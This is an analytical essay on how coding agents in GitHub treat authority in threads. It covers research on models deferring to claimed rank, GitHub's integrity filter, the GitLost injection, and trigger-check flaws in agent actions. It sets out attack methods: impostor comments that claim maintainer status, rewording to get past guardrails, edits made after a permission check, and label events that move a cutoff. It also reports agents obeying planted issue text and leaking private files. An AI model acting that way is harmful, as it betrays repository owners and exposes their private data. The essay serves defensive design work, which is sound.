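A model has already learned what the names and titles in a thread mean before any harness gives it a rule. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these meanings matter. It first appeared in 2025 and used models from 2024.

The researchers took 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added two instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. They used six such pairs and gave each instruction in a pair priority in turn. In the main test, they put the priority instruction in the system message, and the task and the competing instruction in the user's message. In a second test, they put both instructions in one user message and distinguished them only by their stated sources, which were a chief executive and an intern, an article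 in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. They did not tell the model to prefer either.

Their measure leaves out answers that satisfied neither instruction. If R₁ is the share of answers that followed only the priority instruction and R₂ the share that followed only its rival, the priority adherence ratio is R₁ / (R₁ + R₂). As percentages, the results were:

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
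|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

In every row, the figures in the last three columns are all higher than the figure for system over user. Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies, which models absorb from ordinary text, influence them more than the message roles that companies add later in training.

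The table supports only a weaker claim. The second test varied the order of the two instructions and which one had the higher status, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Qwen scores only slightly above that for the chief executive and the journal, and Claude scores well below it. When Claude followed just one of the two instructions, it followed the intern's about twice as often as the chief executive's. Only the majority moved all three models in the expected direction, and only GPT-4o mini deferred clearly to all three kinds of status.

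The first column is also hard to interpret because the user's message came last and contained the task, while the system message held only a formatting rule. A tendency to follow the later text, or the text nearest the task, would lower the score regardless of how the model treated rank. The second test put both instructions in one message, so the two tests differ in position and layout as well as in the source of authority. The instructions were also very simple, and each conversation lasted one turn.

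Laddha and colleagues removed most of these confounds. They placed one line of policy, labelled as the operator's, at the start of the conversation, either in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or in an ordinary user message, with the same wording. On tasks where the model had to choose a tool or a file, the policy prevailed less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points across all 14 models, with or without reasoning. The official channel therefore gave the policy no extra authority on these tasks. All the models were open-weight, and closed models from the largest companies may behave differently.

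### Which claims move models most

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) shares four authors with *Control Illusion* and reports a later, more detailed experiment. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of incompatible but harmless instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity or that it lowers it. They also wrote 400 short prefixes, averaging eight words, that add social pressure without changing the task, and always placed the prefix before the second instruction of the pair. Hierarchical prefixes claim a high status, cite somebody's approval or order the model to prioritise that instruction. Social prefixes appeal to things like past favours or what others do, emotional prefixes appeal to distress or guilt, and narrative prefixes set up a story or a hypothetical case.

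The table gives the averages for five open-weight models, as percentages of answers. The small remainder in each row did neither task.

| Text before the second instruction | Followed only the second | Attempted both | Followed only the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 87.2 | 9.0 |
| Nonsense of similar length | 26.3 | 42.3 | 30.3 |
| Narrative prefix | 37.8 | 40.4 | 21.2 |
| Emotional prefix | 44.6 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
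| Social prefix | 45.4 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| Hierarchical prefix | 55.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 |

Without a prefix, the models usually tried to follow everyone's instructions. A nonsense prefix made them do this less often, partly because the Qwen models sometimes used it as a heading. The effect of a hierarchical prefix should therefore be measured against a nonsense prefix. The difference is about 29 points, which is large for eight words that contain no evidence.

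Hierarchical prefixes had the strongest effect on four of the five models. Mistral-7B, the least responsive model overall, responded slightly more to narrative prefixes. But the hierarchical category includes orders to focus on one task, which claim no rank. These orders were among the most effective prefixes, as were appeals to past patience and kindness. Some of the apparent respect for authority may therefore be a response to emphasis.

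When the researchers put a prefix before the first instruction instead of the second, it had very little effect, and the models attempted both tasks in more than 60% of cases. They therefore kept it before the second, where they could measure an effect, and they acknowledge that their results mix social influence with a preference for recent text. This is another limit that matters for threads, because an impostor who comments last in a thread printed by date would benefit from both.

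The two studies disagree about consensus. A majority was the strongest cue in *Control Illusion*, but appeals to what most people or most AI systems do ranked near the bottom in the later experiment. However, the studies tested different claims. "Most assistants can do this" is little more than encouragement, so it gives a model less reason to comply than "most experts want this." Small wording changes also mattered within each category. The ten best prefixes got the models to follow only the second instruction in 74% to 85% of cases, and the ten worst did so in fewer than 11%. A person who can try several phrasings would therefore do better than the averages suggest.

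Claims of expertise can also change what a model reports as fact. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small open-weight models medical questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and attributed the hint to people of varying expertise. The models deferred more as the supposed expertise rose, although no prompt had ranked those people. The signal for the correct answer faded in a late layer, and step-by-step reasoning only partly restored it. Laddha and colleagues cite a similar result by Kumar and Chopra, in which a note that called a wrong trivia answer "verified" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models.

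For a coding agent, this matters most when it can't test what a commenter says, as with the request to delete a check on incoming data. If the commenter says he is a database specialist, the agent may have only that claim and his explanation to judge the request by.

### When the label belongs to another agent

In the experiments so far, deference changed a piece of writing or an answer to a question. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined how deference affects an agent that delegates real work. In their benchmark, an orchestrating agent can't change any files itself, so it has to delegate the work to subagents. It chooses among four of them from a list that displays an identity for each. The identity may be the model's name, its tier (the maker's strongest model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator.

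In every task, one of the four subagents has a hidden harmful goal and the other three work for the user. The threat might be a malicious skill file or a web page with planted instructions. The researchers showed the identities truthfully, swapped or reversed them, or hid them. They ran 1,890 tasks on eight orchestrating models under three harnesses, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi, and obtained 27,826 valid runs. A language model judged the runs, and on a sample it agreed well but not perfectly with human experts.

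Nobody had told the orchestrators to trust their own family, yet the family label had a strong effect. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect shrank at each later stage. Reversing the labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator assigned work to the risky subagent from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share in which that subagent's response determined what was done from 18.1% to 25.3%.

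These figures may overstate the effect of the labels. In the paired cases Mao and colleagues describe, the labels and the set of models behind them both changed, so some of the difference could come from the models.

After another subagent had contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still adopted or carried out the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100.0% across the 16 combinations of model and harness. That average covers every kind of identity display, so it measures how often the orchestrator keeps following a trusted source, whatever the reason for the trust.

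The researchers also tried three remedies with the model Minimax-M3. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measures, though harm at the end of the task rose slightly under two of the three harnesses. Requiring a check before any change helped where the harness returned enough evidence to check. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine increased harm at the end of the task under all three harnesses, by 6.5 points in OpenCode, 2.8 in Pi and 0.2 in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that proof makes a label more credible without making the subagent's advice any safer.

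Any scheme built on verified roles risks making the agent less careful. A correct label tells the agent that a message came from Mara, but she may have pasted someone else's text or been mistaken, and the verification gives the agent a reason to stop looking for the error.

### When the tag and the text disagree

The third comment in the thread would reach the model with a low rank in its tag, but the commenter claims a high rank by saying she is Mara. Under the rule, the model should go by the tag, and the good models in ManyIH-Bench would probably do so most of the time. But the model has only just been given the meaning of the tag's number, whereas words like "maintainer" were associated with authority in much of its training text. If Geng and colleagues are right that such learned associations drive models' behavior, her claim has an advantage over the tag. She can also reword it each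 time it fails, while the tag stays the same.

Of the experiments described here, one by Yang and colleagues comes closest to directly testing written permissions against claimed ones. Models guarded confidential records under a list of who was allowed to see them, and some simulated users falsely claimed to be authorised. The models protected the records less well as the conversations grew longer. This is consistent with the worry that models can be swayed by claimed rank, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the false claims from the effect of a long conversation.

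A harness could try to use the same tendency by replacing "Privilege 1" with a phrase such as "written by a maintainer of this project". Models might well give more weight to that than to a number. But anybody can type the phrase into a comment, and the copy would be persuasive for the same reason as the harness's label.

Tags can still help when mistakes are easy to correct. If Mara and Theo disagree about a test and a developer will read the change before it is merged, a label that steers the agent correctly nine times out of ten saves the developer some work, and she can correct the tenth case. But one wrong decision about the release settings could affect everyone who installs the program. The harness already has a record that the new account lacks write permission, so the model doesn't need to decide whether that account may change those settings.

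## Filtering text by author before the agent reads it

If the harness removes the new account's comment before it builds the model's input, the commenter can't persuade the model, however she words her claim. The integrity filter that GitHub Next built for GitHub Agentic Workflows does this based on an item's integrity level, ignoring the wording. GitHub Next prefers this to searching text for suspicious instructions because attackers learn to rephrase.

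Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs when something happens in a repository. A maintainer describes a job in plain English, such as sorting new issues, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow. GitHub opened a public preview on 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026) and made the tool generally available for every repository on github.com on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

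### From a tool call to a shorter thread

Suppose the user runs the date fix as one of these workflows, in a public repository. The agent requests the thread by calling a tool. The call goes to a gateway, a separate program that stands between the agent and GitHub, and the filtering happens there:

1. The gateway fetches the comments, along with GitHub's record of each author's association.
2. A guard, which is a component that understands GitHub's records, gives each comment a set of tags that represents its integrity level.
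3. A reference monitor compares each set of tags with the minimum for this workflow.
4. The gateway removes the comments that fall short, logs each removal, and returns the rest to the agent.

The reference monitor compares sets of tags without interpreting them, so GitHub Next can add another source of text by writing a new guard, without changing the monitor. GitHub Next plans to extend the system to Slack and Jira. Group chats have no merges, so a guard for one would need some other sign of endorsement.

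GitHub's reference documentation, as it stood in May 2026, defines five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch (the main line of code), whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by an OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR; pull requests from within a public repository and not from a copy of it; everything in a private repository; trusted bots and users |
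| unapproved | Items by a CONTRIBUTOR or FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR |
| none | Everything else, including items by a FIRST_TIMER or by someone whose association is NONE |
| blocked | Items by anyone on the project's list of blocked users |

The min-integrity setting determines the minimum level an item needs for the agent to see it, and can be any level except blocked. If the minimum is "approved", the agent sees approved and merged items. Workflows in public repositories default to "approved". Private repositories, and internal ones that a whole company can see, have no filter by default.

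The guard checks author association, not write permission, so a comment by a member who can't change the code would count as approved, just like Mara's.

### The read and write rules

Integrity filtering is one part of a security model called decentralized information flow control. In this model, every agent and every piece of data has two sets of tags. Secrecy tags record where data came from, such as a particular private repository. Integrity tags record how far the system trusts it. Call the agent's sets Sₐ and Iₐ, and those of the resource it wants to use Sᵣ and Iᵣ. Then:

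- The agent may read the resource if Sᵣ ⊆ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊇ Iₐ.
- The agent may write to the resource if Sᵣ ⊇ Sₐ and Iᵣ ⊆ Iₐ.

The agent can read an item only if it has clearance for every secret in the item and the item has at least the integrity that the agent requires. The agent can write to a destination only if the destination has clearance for every secret the agent may have read and requires no more integrity than the agent has.

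Each level can be written as a set of tags that includes the tags of the levels below it. With the tags U, A and M, "none" is the empty set, "unapproved" is {U}, "approved" is {U, A} and "merged" is {U, A, M}. An agent whose minimum level is "approved" has Iₐ = {U, A}. Mara's comment has the same two tags, so the agent may read it. Theo's has only U and the new account's has none, so the monitor removes both comments.

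Anything a model reads can affect its output, and nobody can reliably trace a line of code it writes to one comment. The rule for writing therefore treats all the model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy text it was allowed to see. An agent that accepts Theo's comments has Iₐ = {U}, so it couldn't write to anything that requires {U, A}.

GitHub's gateway documentation, *gh aw mcpg*, describes an "allow-only" policy, which restricts what the agent can read from a server, and a "write-sink" policy, which restricts where it can write. GitHub also limits writing through what it calls safe outputs. The agent proposes an action, such as posting a comment, and a separate job carries it out only if the maintainer declared that kind of action in advance.

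### The thread at each threshold

The example thread has one author at each of three levels, so every change of threshold makes a difference:

| Minimum | Mara (MEMBER) | Theo (CONTRIBUTOR) | New account (NONE) | What GitHub recommends it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| merged | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Code review and refactoring |
| approved | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Most workflows, including documentation |
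| unapproved | Visible | Visible | Hidden | Sorting new issues |
| none | Visible | Visible | Visible | Detecting spam |

At the default level, "approved", the agent receives Mara's decision to keep the export format but not the request to change the release settings. But it also misses Theo's warning that an existing test expects the wrong date. If the agent fixes the parser correctly, that test will fail, and the agent may conclude that its fix was wrong.

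"Unapproved" gives the best result here because Theo has contributed before and happens to be right. It would also admit a hostile commenter who had once corrected a spelling mistake. At "merged", the agent sees no comments, because comments can't be merged, so it has to work from the user's request and the code.

The issue's opening post has its own author, so it gets its own level. If an outsider reported the bug, an agent at "approved" could see Mara's reply but not the report she replied to.

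The filter doesn't rank the comments it lets through. When it is set to "unapproved", Mara's and Theo's comments both arrive as ordinary tool output, and the model has to choose between them if they conflict. A harness could combine the filter with the privilege tags that Zhang and colleagues tested. The filter would remove comments from authors the agent has no reason to read, and the tags would help the agent weigh the rest.

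### Changing the level of a person or a comment

A project can override these levels by listing trusted users, whose items then count as at least "approved", and blocked users, whose items the agent never sees. It can also choose approval labels, which raise an issue or pull request to "approved", and refusal labels, which lower it to "none".

GitHub labels apply to whole issues and pull requests, so they are poorly suited to endorsing a single comment. A project can enable endorsement by reaction for this purpose. By default, a thumbs-up or heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or "confused" face lowers it to "none".

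Suppose a fourth person, Ines, joins the thread. She has no history with the project, but she attaches a small file that reproduces the bug every time. GitHub gives her comment the association NONE, so only an agent at the lowest threshold sees it. Mara tries the file and adds a thumbs-up. The results change as follows:

| Minimum | Visible before the thumbs-up | Visible after it |
|---|---|---|
| merged | No comments | No comments |
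| approved | Mara | Mara, Ines |
| unapproved | Mara, Theo | Mara, Theo, Ines |
| none | All four | All four |

At the default threshold, the agent now sees a complete newcomer's comment but still doesn't see Theo's, because nobody endorsed it. Mara would have to react to Theo's comment too.

GitHub has published two accounts of how overrides combine when several apply to one item. In GitHub Next's account, the author's association sets the starting level. Trusted lists, approval labels and endorsing reactions can then raise it, in that order. A disapproving reaction caps the resulting level, and a block overrides everything else.

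The reference documentation instead starts from a base level that also takes account of merging and whether the repository is private. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, its level is at least "approved".
4. If the item has an approval label, its level is at least "approved".
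5. Otherwise, it keeps its base level.

The two methods treat blocked users, trusted users and approval labels the same way. GitHub Next's order leaves out refusal labels, and the documentation's order leaves out reactions, which the documentation describes separately. For example, if Theo is on the trusted list and Mara gives his comment a thumbs-down, GitHub Next's order hides the comment. The documentation's order applies the rule for trusted authors first, which would leave the comment visible.

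The accounts also differ on what disapproval does. GitHub Next describes it as a cap, which can only lower a level. According to the documentation, a disapproving reaction *sets* the level to a value the project chooses. The difference is harmless with the default value, "none". But one of the documentation's examples uses "unapproved", which would let Mara's thumbs-down on the impostor's comment raise the comment's level from "none" to "unapproved". An agent that sorts issues could then read the comment. GitHub is very unlikely to have intended this, but a project that uses reactions should try both cases with harmless comments before relying on them.

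### Where the levels are too generous

Merging is justifiably the strongest endorsement in the system, because someone with write permission accepted the change and a commit can't change afterwards. But reviewers mostly check whether code works, and the same change may include code comments, documentation, or an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. Merging raises all of it to the highest level. The filter would remove a stranger's instruction from the thread, then pass the same instruction in a code comment once Mara had merged the file. A project that uses coding agents should therefore review changes to instruction files as carefully as changes to code.

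The pull request also counts as merged, whoever opened it. The author can edit its description later, which isn't possible with a commit. A workflow set to "merged" could therefore read a stranger's description of an old pull request while ignoring what Mara wrote that morning.

In a private repository, everything counts as approved, so setting the minimum to "approved" removes only people the project has blocked or refused by label. This rule assumes that outsiders can't write in a private repository. An account like the false Mara's couldn't comment without an invitation, but someone else can still bring in outsiders' words, as when a support team copies customers' emails into issues. The rule also gives a contractor with the Read role the same level as the people who run the project.

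GitHub Next also acknowledges that the filter still treats a maintainer's account as trusted after somebody has taken it over. Once the project notices, it can add the account to its blocked list. But some workflows run setup steps before the agent starts, for example to download a thread and save it in a file. During those steps, a separate proxy filters GitHub's command-line program, applying the minimum level but not the blocked list or the refusal labels. A blocked maintainer's comments could still reach the agent through such a file.

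Saved data raises a similar problem, because an agent that reads strangers' comments might store notes that an agent with a stricter filter later uses. GitHub (2026) began separating cached storage by integrity level in March.

GitHub backs up the filter with other layers of protection. Its *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take control of a component, such as the agent's container, and make it do anything within its privileges. The other layers are meant to limit the damage. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists their principles, which include keeping secrets away from agents and vetting every write. A maintainer can weaken these layers too. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover workflows that give an agent direct write permission or add custom jobs.

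### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed an attack on Agentic Workflows that it named GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply, and it could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The agent followed it, read a file in a private repository, and posted the contents in public. The researchers got past guardrails against such requests by changing the wording.

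The workflow depended on the false assumptions that the agent would not follow instructions in the text of a public issue and would not publish the private files it could access.

MCP Directory's *GitLost* lists integrity filtering among the defences that were running and missed the attack, but the evidence it reproduces doesn't establish this. The compiled workflow had an integrity guard on its GitHub tools, but the guard's minimum level was a variable set only when the workflow ran. GitHub's documented default for a public repository would have set it to "approved".

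Even at that level, the guard may have had nothing to remove. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories. An issue posted from the owner's account would have counted as approved. The text may also have bypassed the guard, which checks what GitHub's tools return, because some harnesses paste the triggering issue into the prompt before the agent calls any tool. The compiled configuration doesn't settle which of these happened, so GitLost doesn't show whether the filter would have stopped a stranger's text.

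Integrity filtering could not have protected the private file. It was a README on the default branch, which counts as merged, so an agent could read it at any threshold. The model's secrecy half is relevant here. To read the file, the agent must have the private repository's tag in its secrecy set. The public issue's secrecy set is empty, so the write rule forbids the agent to comment there.

When GitHub Next described the filter, the system tracked secrecy tags but didn't enforce this rule, and GitHub Next warned that the system couldn't prevent leaks between repositories. In Noma's workflow, the policy on outgoing comments accepted everything.

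GitHub soon had a default defence against such leaks. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request of 12 July, let projects opt out of new protections against moving private data to public places. They can exempt particular tool servers or switch the protections off entirely, but the compiler rejects the second option in strict mode. GitHub did not present the change as a response to GitLost. GitHub (2026) announced the opt-out the next day, and in September it added automatic data-flow policies for workflows that log in through a GitHub App, an identity with its own permissions.

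Several developers objected that Noma had created the problem. According to GitHub's guide to the tools, an agent can read only its own repository and public ones by default. It needs additional credentials to read other private repositories, and the researchers had supplied them. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. The critics are right about the cause, but the setup is plausible. GitHub's announcement of the public preview quoted a customer who liked using the workflows for changes that span several repositories.

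A project should limit what its agent can read even when it also filters text by author. An agent that answers public issues rarely needs private files, and GitHub has a setting that restricts it to the current repository. That setting works regardless of who wrote the issue or how its text reached the model.

### What the filter costs newcomers

The first person to find a bug may be a user who has never worked on the program, and at the default threshold the agent won't see their report. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. In one week around the end of March 2026, the filter removed items 439 times across 13 workflow runs, always because the item fell short of "approved". Two workflows for sorting new issues accounted for 315 of the removals (72%), so the filter was hiding newcomers' issues mostly from the agents whose job was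 to read them.

Those are removals, so one issue may account for several of them. We also can't tell from the count how many of the hidden items were useful and how many were spam. Still, it suggests that using a single threshold for every workflow would be a mistake.

The loss is worse because the gateway returns a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing. An agent at "approved" could therefore report that Mara was the only person to comment on the bug. Maintainers can look up each removed comment's author and the reason for its removal in the log. A harness could also give the agent the number of hidden comments without their text, so the agent could tell the user that the summary is incomplete.

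GitHub handles this by dividing the work between agents. In GitHub's *Example*, an agent called Repo Assist first classifies new issues and pull requests. It can add labels and comments but can't change code. Agents that can change code run at the "approved" or "merged" level, and maintainers can use reactions to pass outsiders' contributions on to these agents.

GitHub's Repo Assist example sets its minimum to "unapproved", which still filters out anyone whose association is NONE, even though GitHub says the agent sees all incoming content, including from untrusted users, so that the project silently ignores nothing. The filter would remove Ines's report at the first step. An agent meant to read everything has to run at "none". GitHub's definitions of NONE and FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR also overlap, so whether an agent running at "unapproved" sees a newcomer's content may depend on which label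 GitHub attaches.

GitHub argues that an agent that reads everyone's text is safe because the system blocks any action the maintainer didn't declare. GitLost gives reason to doubt that this is enough, since the workflow in that case declared only a comment as output. Such an agent should also have no access to private repositories and no ability to apply the project's approval labels, because a stranger might use that ability to get her own issue approved.

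Endorsement by people has problems too, partly because reactions already have other meanings. Maintainers use thumbs-up and hearts to agree with people or thank them. With the default settings, a heart meant to thank a newcomer also lets the agent read her whole comment, including any log or quotation she pasted into it. A "confused" reaction hides the comment from the agent, even though the maintainer may only want more detail. A label such as "agent-approved" takes longer to apply but is much harder to apply by accident.

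Endorsers may also have less authority than the word "maintainer" implies. Reactions count from anyone at "approved" or above, which includes members and collaborators without write permission. GitHub documents no minimum for the person who applies an approval label, and the Triage role is enough to apply one. An author can also edit a comment after someone endorses it, and GitHub documents no rule that cancels the endorsement after an edit.

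GitHub Next argues for the filter partly on the grounds that maintainers can't check everything an agent reads, and endorsement lets them check some of it. For an agent that changes code, requiring endorsement seems reasonable. Mara would have to understand Theo's diagnosis before accepting a fix based on it, so reacting to his comment adds one click. For an agent that sorts new issues, the requirement makes little sense, because maintainers would have to read the issues before the agent could.

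FIDES, a Microsoft research project that GitHub Next cites as a similar approach, also labels data by secrecy and integrity, but instead of removing untrusted text, it can hide the text from the model that plans the work. The planning model receives a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the hidden text. If it needs a fact from that text, it can query a second model that has no tools and can return only a restricted form of answer, such as yes or no.

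That would suit an agent that sorts issues, which could find out whether Ines's report is about dates without reading the rest of her comment. It would be less useful to the agent fixing the bug. Theo's comment is valuable because it contains an idea the agent may not have had, and an agent limited to yes-or-no questions would have to suspect the time zone before it could ask about it.

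## Checking who starts the agent and which text that covers

The coding agents that Anthropic, GitHub, OpenAI and Google offer for use on GitHub all have some form of trigger check on the person who starts a run. This is simpler than filtering a thread, and it stops strangers from starting the agent. But it doesn't check who wrote the text that the agent reads during the run, which may come from dozens of people.

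### From Mara's comment to the prompt

Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs Claude as an automated job in a repository. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes it as a wrapper around Anthropic's general toolkit for building agents. The wrapper handles GitHub-specific work, such as interpreting the event that started the job, fetching the issue and building the prompt.

Suppose Mara starts it on the example thread by posting a comment that mentions @claude. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, reproduces the relevant code as part of an investigation for the company GMO Flatt Security. The run goes like this:

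1. GitHub sends an event, which records what happened and which account did it. The default setup listens for new comments, reviews and issues, and continues only if the text contains "@claude".
2. The action takes the account name from the event and asks GitHub what permission that account has in the repository.
3. If the answer is write or admin, the run starts. Otherwise it stops.
4. The action fetches the thread and builds the prompt from it.

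The second step looks up a permission instead of reading the author association, so an organisation member who can't change the code can't start the agent. Theo and the new account would both fail the check.

Mara passes, and the action then collects their comments along with hers, having checked only Mara's permission. Anthropic's *Security* recommends that public projects list the accounts whose comments Claude may see, but this is optional, and somebody has to maintain the list by hand. The action also strips out invisible characters and other hidden text, but this doesn't affect the new account's comment, which is in plain view.

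Permission to start a run therefore doesn't mean that every text the agent reads during the run can be trusted. By mentioning Claude, Mara showed that she wants the bug fixed, but not that she approves of the third comment or has even read it.

Even a careful maintainer may approve text she hasn't seen when she starts the agent on a thread. A pull request's description can contain text that the web page doesn't display, and people often overlook commit messages. Some projects rely on a maintainer to read the thread first, and let outsiders' text reach an agent only after someone with write permission has labelled the issue. OpenAI's *Security* warns that such projects still need to consider untrusted input.

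### How the other products compare

Copilot's cloud agent, which GitHub used to call its coding agent, has the strictest rule. Only people with write permission can start it, and GitHub states that comments by anyone else are "never presented to the agent". Other pages are less clear. For example, GitHub's troubleshooting guide says only that Copilot doesn't respond to such comments, so it might still read them. Under the stricter wording, Mara's run would include neither the new account's comment nor Theo's.

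The rule mentions comments, but an issue also has a title and a description. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* lists both among what Copilot receives when someone assigns it an issue. If a stranger reported the bug and Mara assigned it to the agent, the agent would apparently receive the stranger's description.

Copilot can also run automatically. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes prompts that a person writes once and Copilot runs on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new issue. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) describes a newer trigger, a comment containing a chosen phrase. Automations work only in private and internal repositories, and by default they ignore events caused by people without write permission.

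Here the trigger check is even weaker evidence of what the person wanted. Only an automation's creator can see it, so Mara might start a colleague's automation by opening an issue, without knowing it exists. A scheduled run has no triggering person to check.

OpenAI's Codex action also requires write permission by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*. The workflow's author supplies the prompt, and OpenAI tells them to clean any text taken from issues, commits or pull requests. Whether the agent sees the new account's comment depends on what the author put in the prompt and which tools the agent has.

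Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* also leaves it to the workflow's owner to decide whether the data is trusted, and recommends runs that a maintainer starts on purpose. However, one of Google's example workflows starts sorting an issue as soon as somebody opens it.

*Gemini Dispatch*, used by Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, lets a comment start the agent if its author association is OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR. Of these, only OWNER implies write permission. A new pull request starts a review unless it comes from a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. Excluding forks works much like a permission check, because people need write permission to create a branch in the original repository.

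Once a run starts, Flutter's prompt tells the model to treat the title, description and request as untrusted, and to use a tool to read more of the discussion. Neither the prompt nor the dispatch file filters comments by author.

An association check is easily mistaken for a permission check. OpenWrt, a router software project, has a workflow with a note that it responds to users with write access, but the line below the note tests for the same three associations as Flutter's workflow. OpenWrt runs a modified copy of Anthropic's action. If that copy still contains the permission lookup, it would reject users who pass the association test but lack write access.

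| Product | Who can start a run by default | Comments by people without write permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | People with write permission | Included unless the project filters them by account name |
| Copilot cloud agent | People with write permission | Hidden |
| Codex action | People with write permission | Depends on the workflow |
| Gemini action, as Flutter uses it | Owners, members and collaborators, by comment; anyone who opens a pull request from within the repository | Not filtered by author, though the prompt calls user input untrusted |

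Of these defaults, only Copilot's protects the run from the false Mara without further work by the project. It has the same drawback as an integrity filter set to "approved".

### Bots that nobody had checked

Anthropic's action used to exempt accounts whose names ended in "[bot]" from its permission lookup, so they could start a run whatever their permission. Such names belong to GitHub Apps, and the exemption was based on the assumption that an administrator must have installed any app active in the repository.

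RyotaK found that this was false. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues in a public repository whose owners never installed it. The action also checked that the account belonged to a person when it was responding to a mention of @claude, but not when it was running a prompt fixed in advance.

Anthropic used the unprotected mode in the repository that holds the action's own code. An attacker who took over that repository could have changed the action's behavior in every project that used it. RyotaK reported the problem on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the missing check.

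Anthropic's action now rejects bots unless the project allows them, either by name or all at once. It still doesn't check an allowed bot's permission, so allowing all bots in a public repository brings back the old assumption. OpenAI has narrowed a similar setting. In October 2025, it described an option in the Codex action that let apps and bots skip the write-permission check. According to its current security page, projects must list their trusted bots one by one.

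Naming a bot settles which program may start the agent, but not whose words that program passes on.

### Text that changes after the check

The action checks Mara's permission shortly before it reads the thread. Security engineers call errors caused by such a gap time-of-check to time-of-use errors. RyotaK found one in the same investigation. The action treated the text it fetched from a trusted person's issue as that person's own words, but other accounts and programs may have permission to edit the issue. An edit made between the check and the fetch would appear under the trusted person's name.

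Anthropic's fix was to ignore any issue or comment edited after the trigger. A small drawback is that if Mara corrects a spelling mistake in her comment a minute after starting the run, the agent may miss the comment. Copilot also works from the thread as it stood at the start. GitHub tells users that Copilot won't take into account comments added to an issue after they assign it, and that they should put new information in the pull request Copilot opens.

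If a colleague with write permission rewrote part of Mara's comment the day before, the text would still pass because nothing changed after the trigger. To catch that edit, the harness has to look up who last edited each comment as well as who posted it.

### A cutoff set by another person's event

To ignore later changes, the action needs to know when the run was triggered. Jha showed in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the action could get this time from the wrong event. Jha's company, CodeAnt AI, reported the flaw to Anthropic in August 2026.

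It affected projects that start the agent by applying a label to an issue. The action checked the permission of the person who had applied the label. But it set the cutoff time from the newest event in the issue's history with the same label name, which was not necessarily the event it had just authorised. The Triage role allows people to apply labels but not to start this agent. Someone with that role could therefore move the cutoff of a maintainer's run, so that comments posted after the maintainer's authorisation would be treated as if they had been posted before it.

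Jha tested the action's unmodified code against simulated GitHub responses. When the maintainer's label event was the only one, a comment posted after it stayed out of the prompt. The action included the comment when someone with the Triage role created a newer event with the same label, but not when the newer event was for a different label.

A second test checked whether the late comment could lead to a change in a repository. The maintainer asked the agent to copy the latest approval value from the thread into a file, and the late comment consisted of such a value. The agent software copied it, committed the file and pushed it. The test used a local substitute for the model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would happen with Claude. The comment contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in tool output would not have helped.

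Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and there was no confirmed fix by 24 August 2026. Jha recommends that the action keep the identifier of the original event throughout the run. If it must search the history, it should accept only an event that the same person triggered before the job arrived, and stop if more than one event matches. Matching the person isn't enough, since a maintainer may apply the same label twice.

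### Projects that turn the check off

Most people who report bugs can't change the code, so an agent that sorts new issues is nearly useless if only people with write permission can start it. Anthropic's action has a setting that lets chosen people, or everyone, start a run without that permission. The documentation calls the setting risky and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions. But Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start a run, and according to RyotaK, many projects inherited the problem from it.

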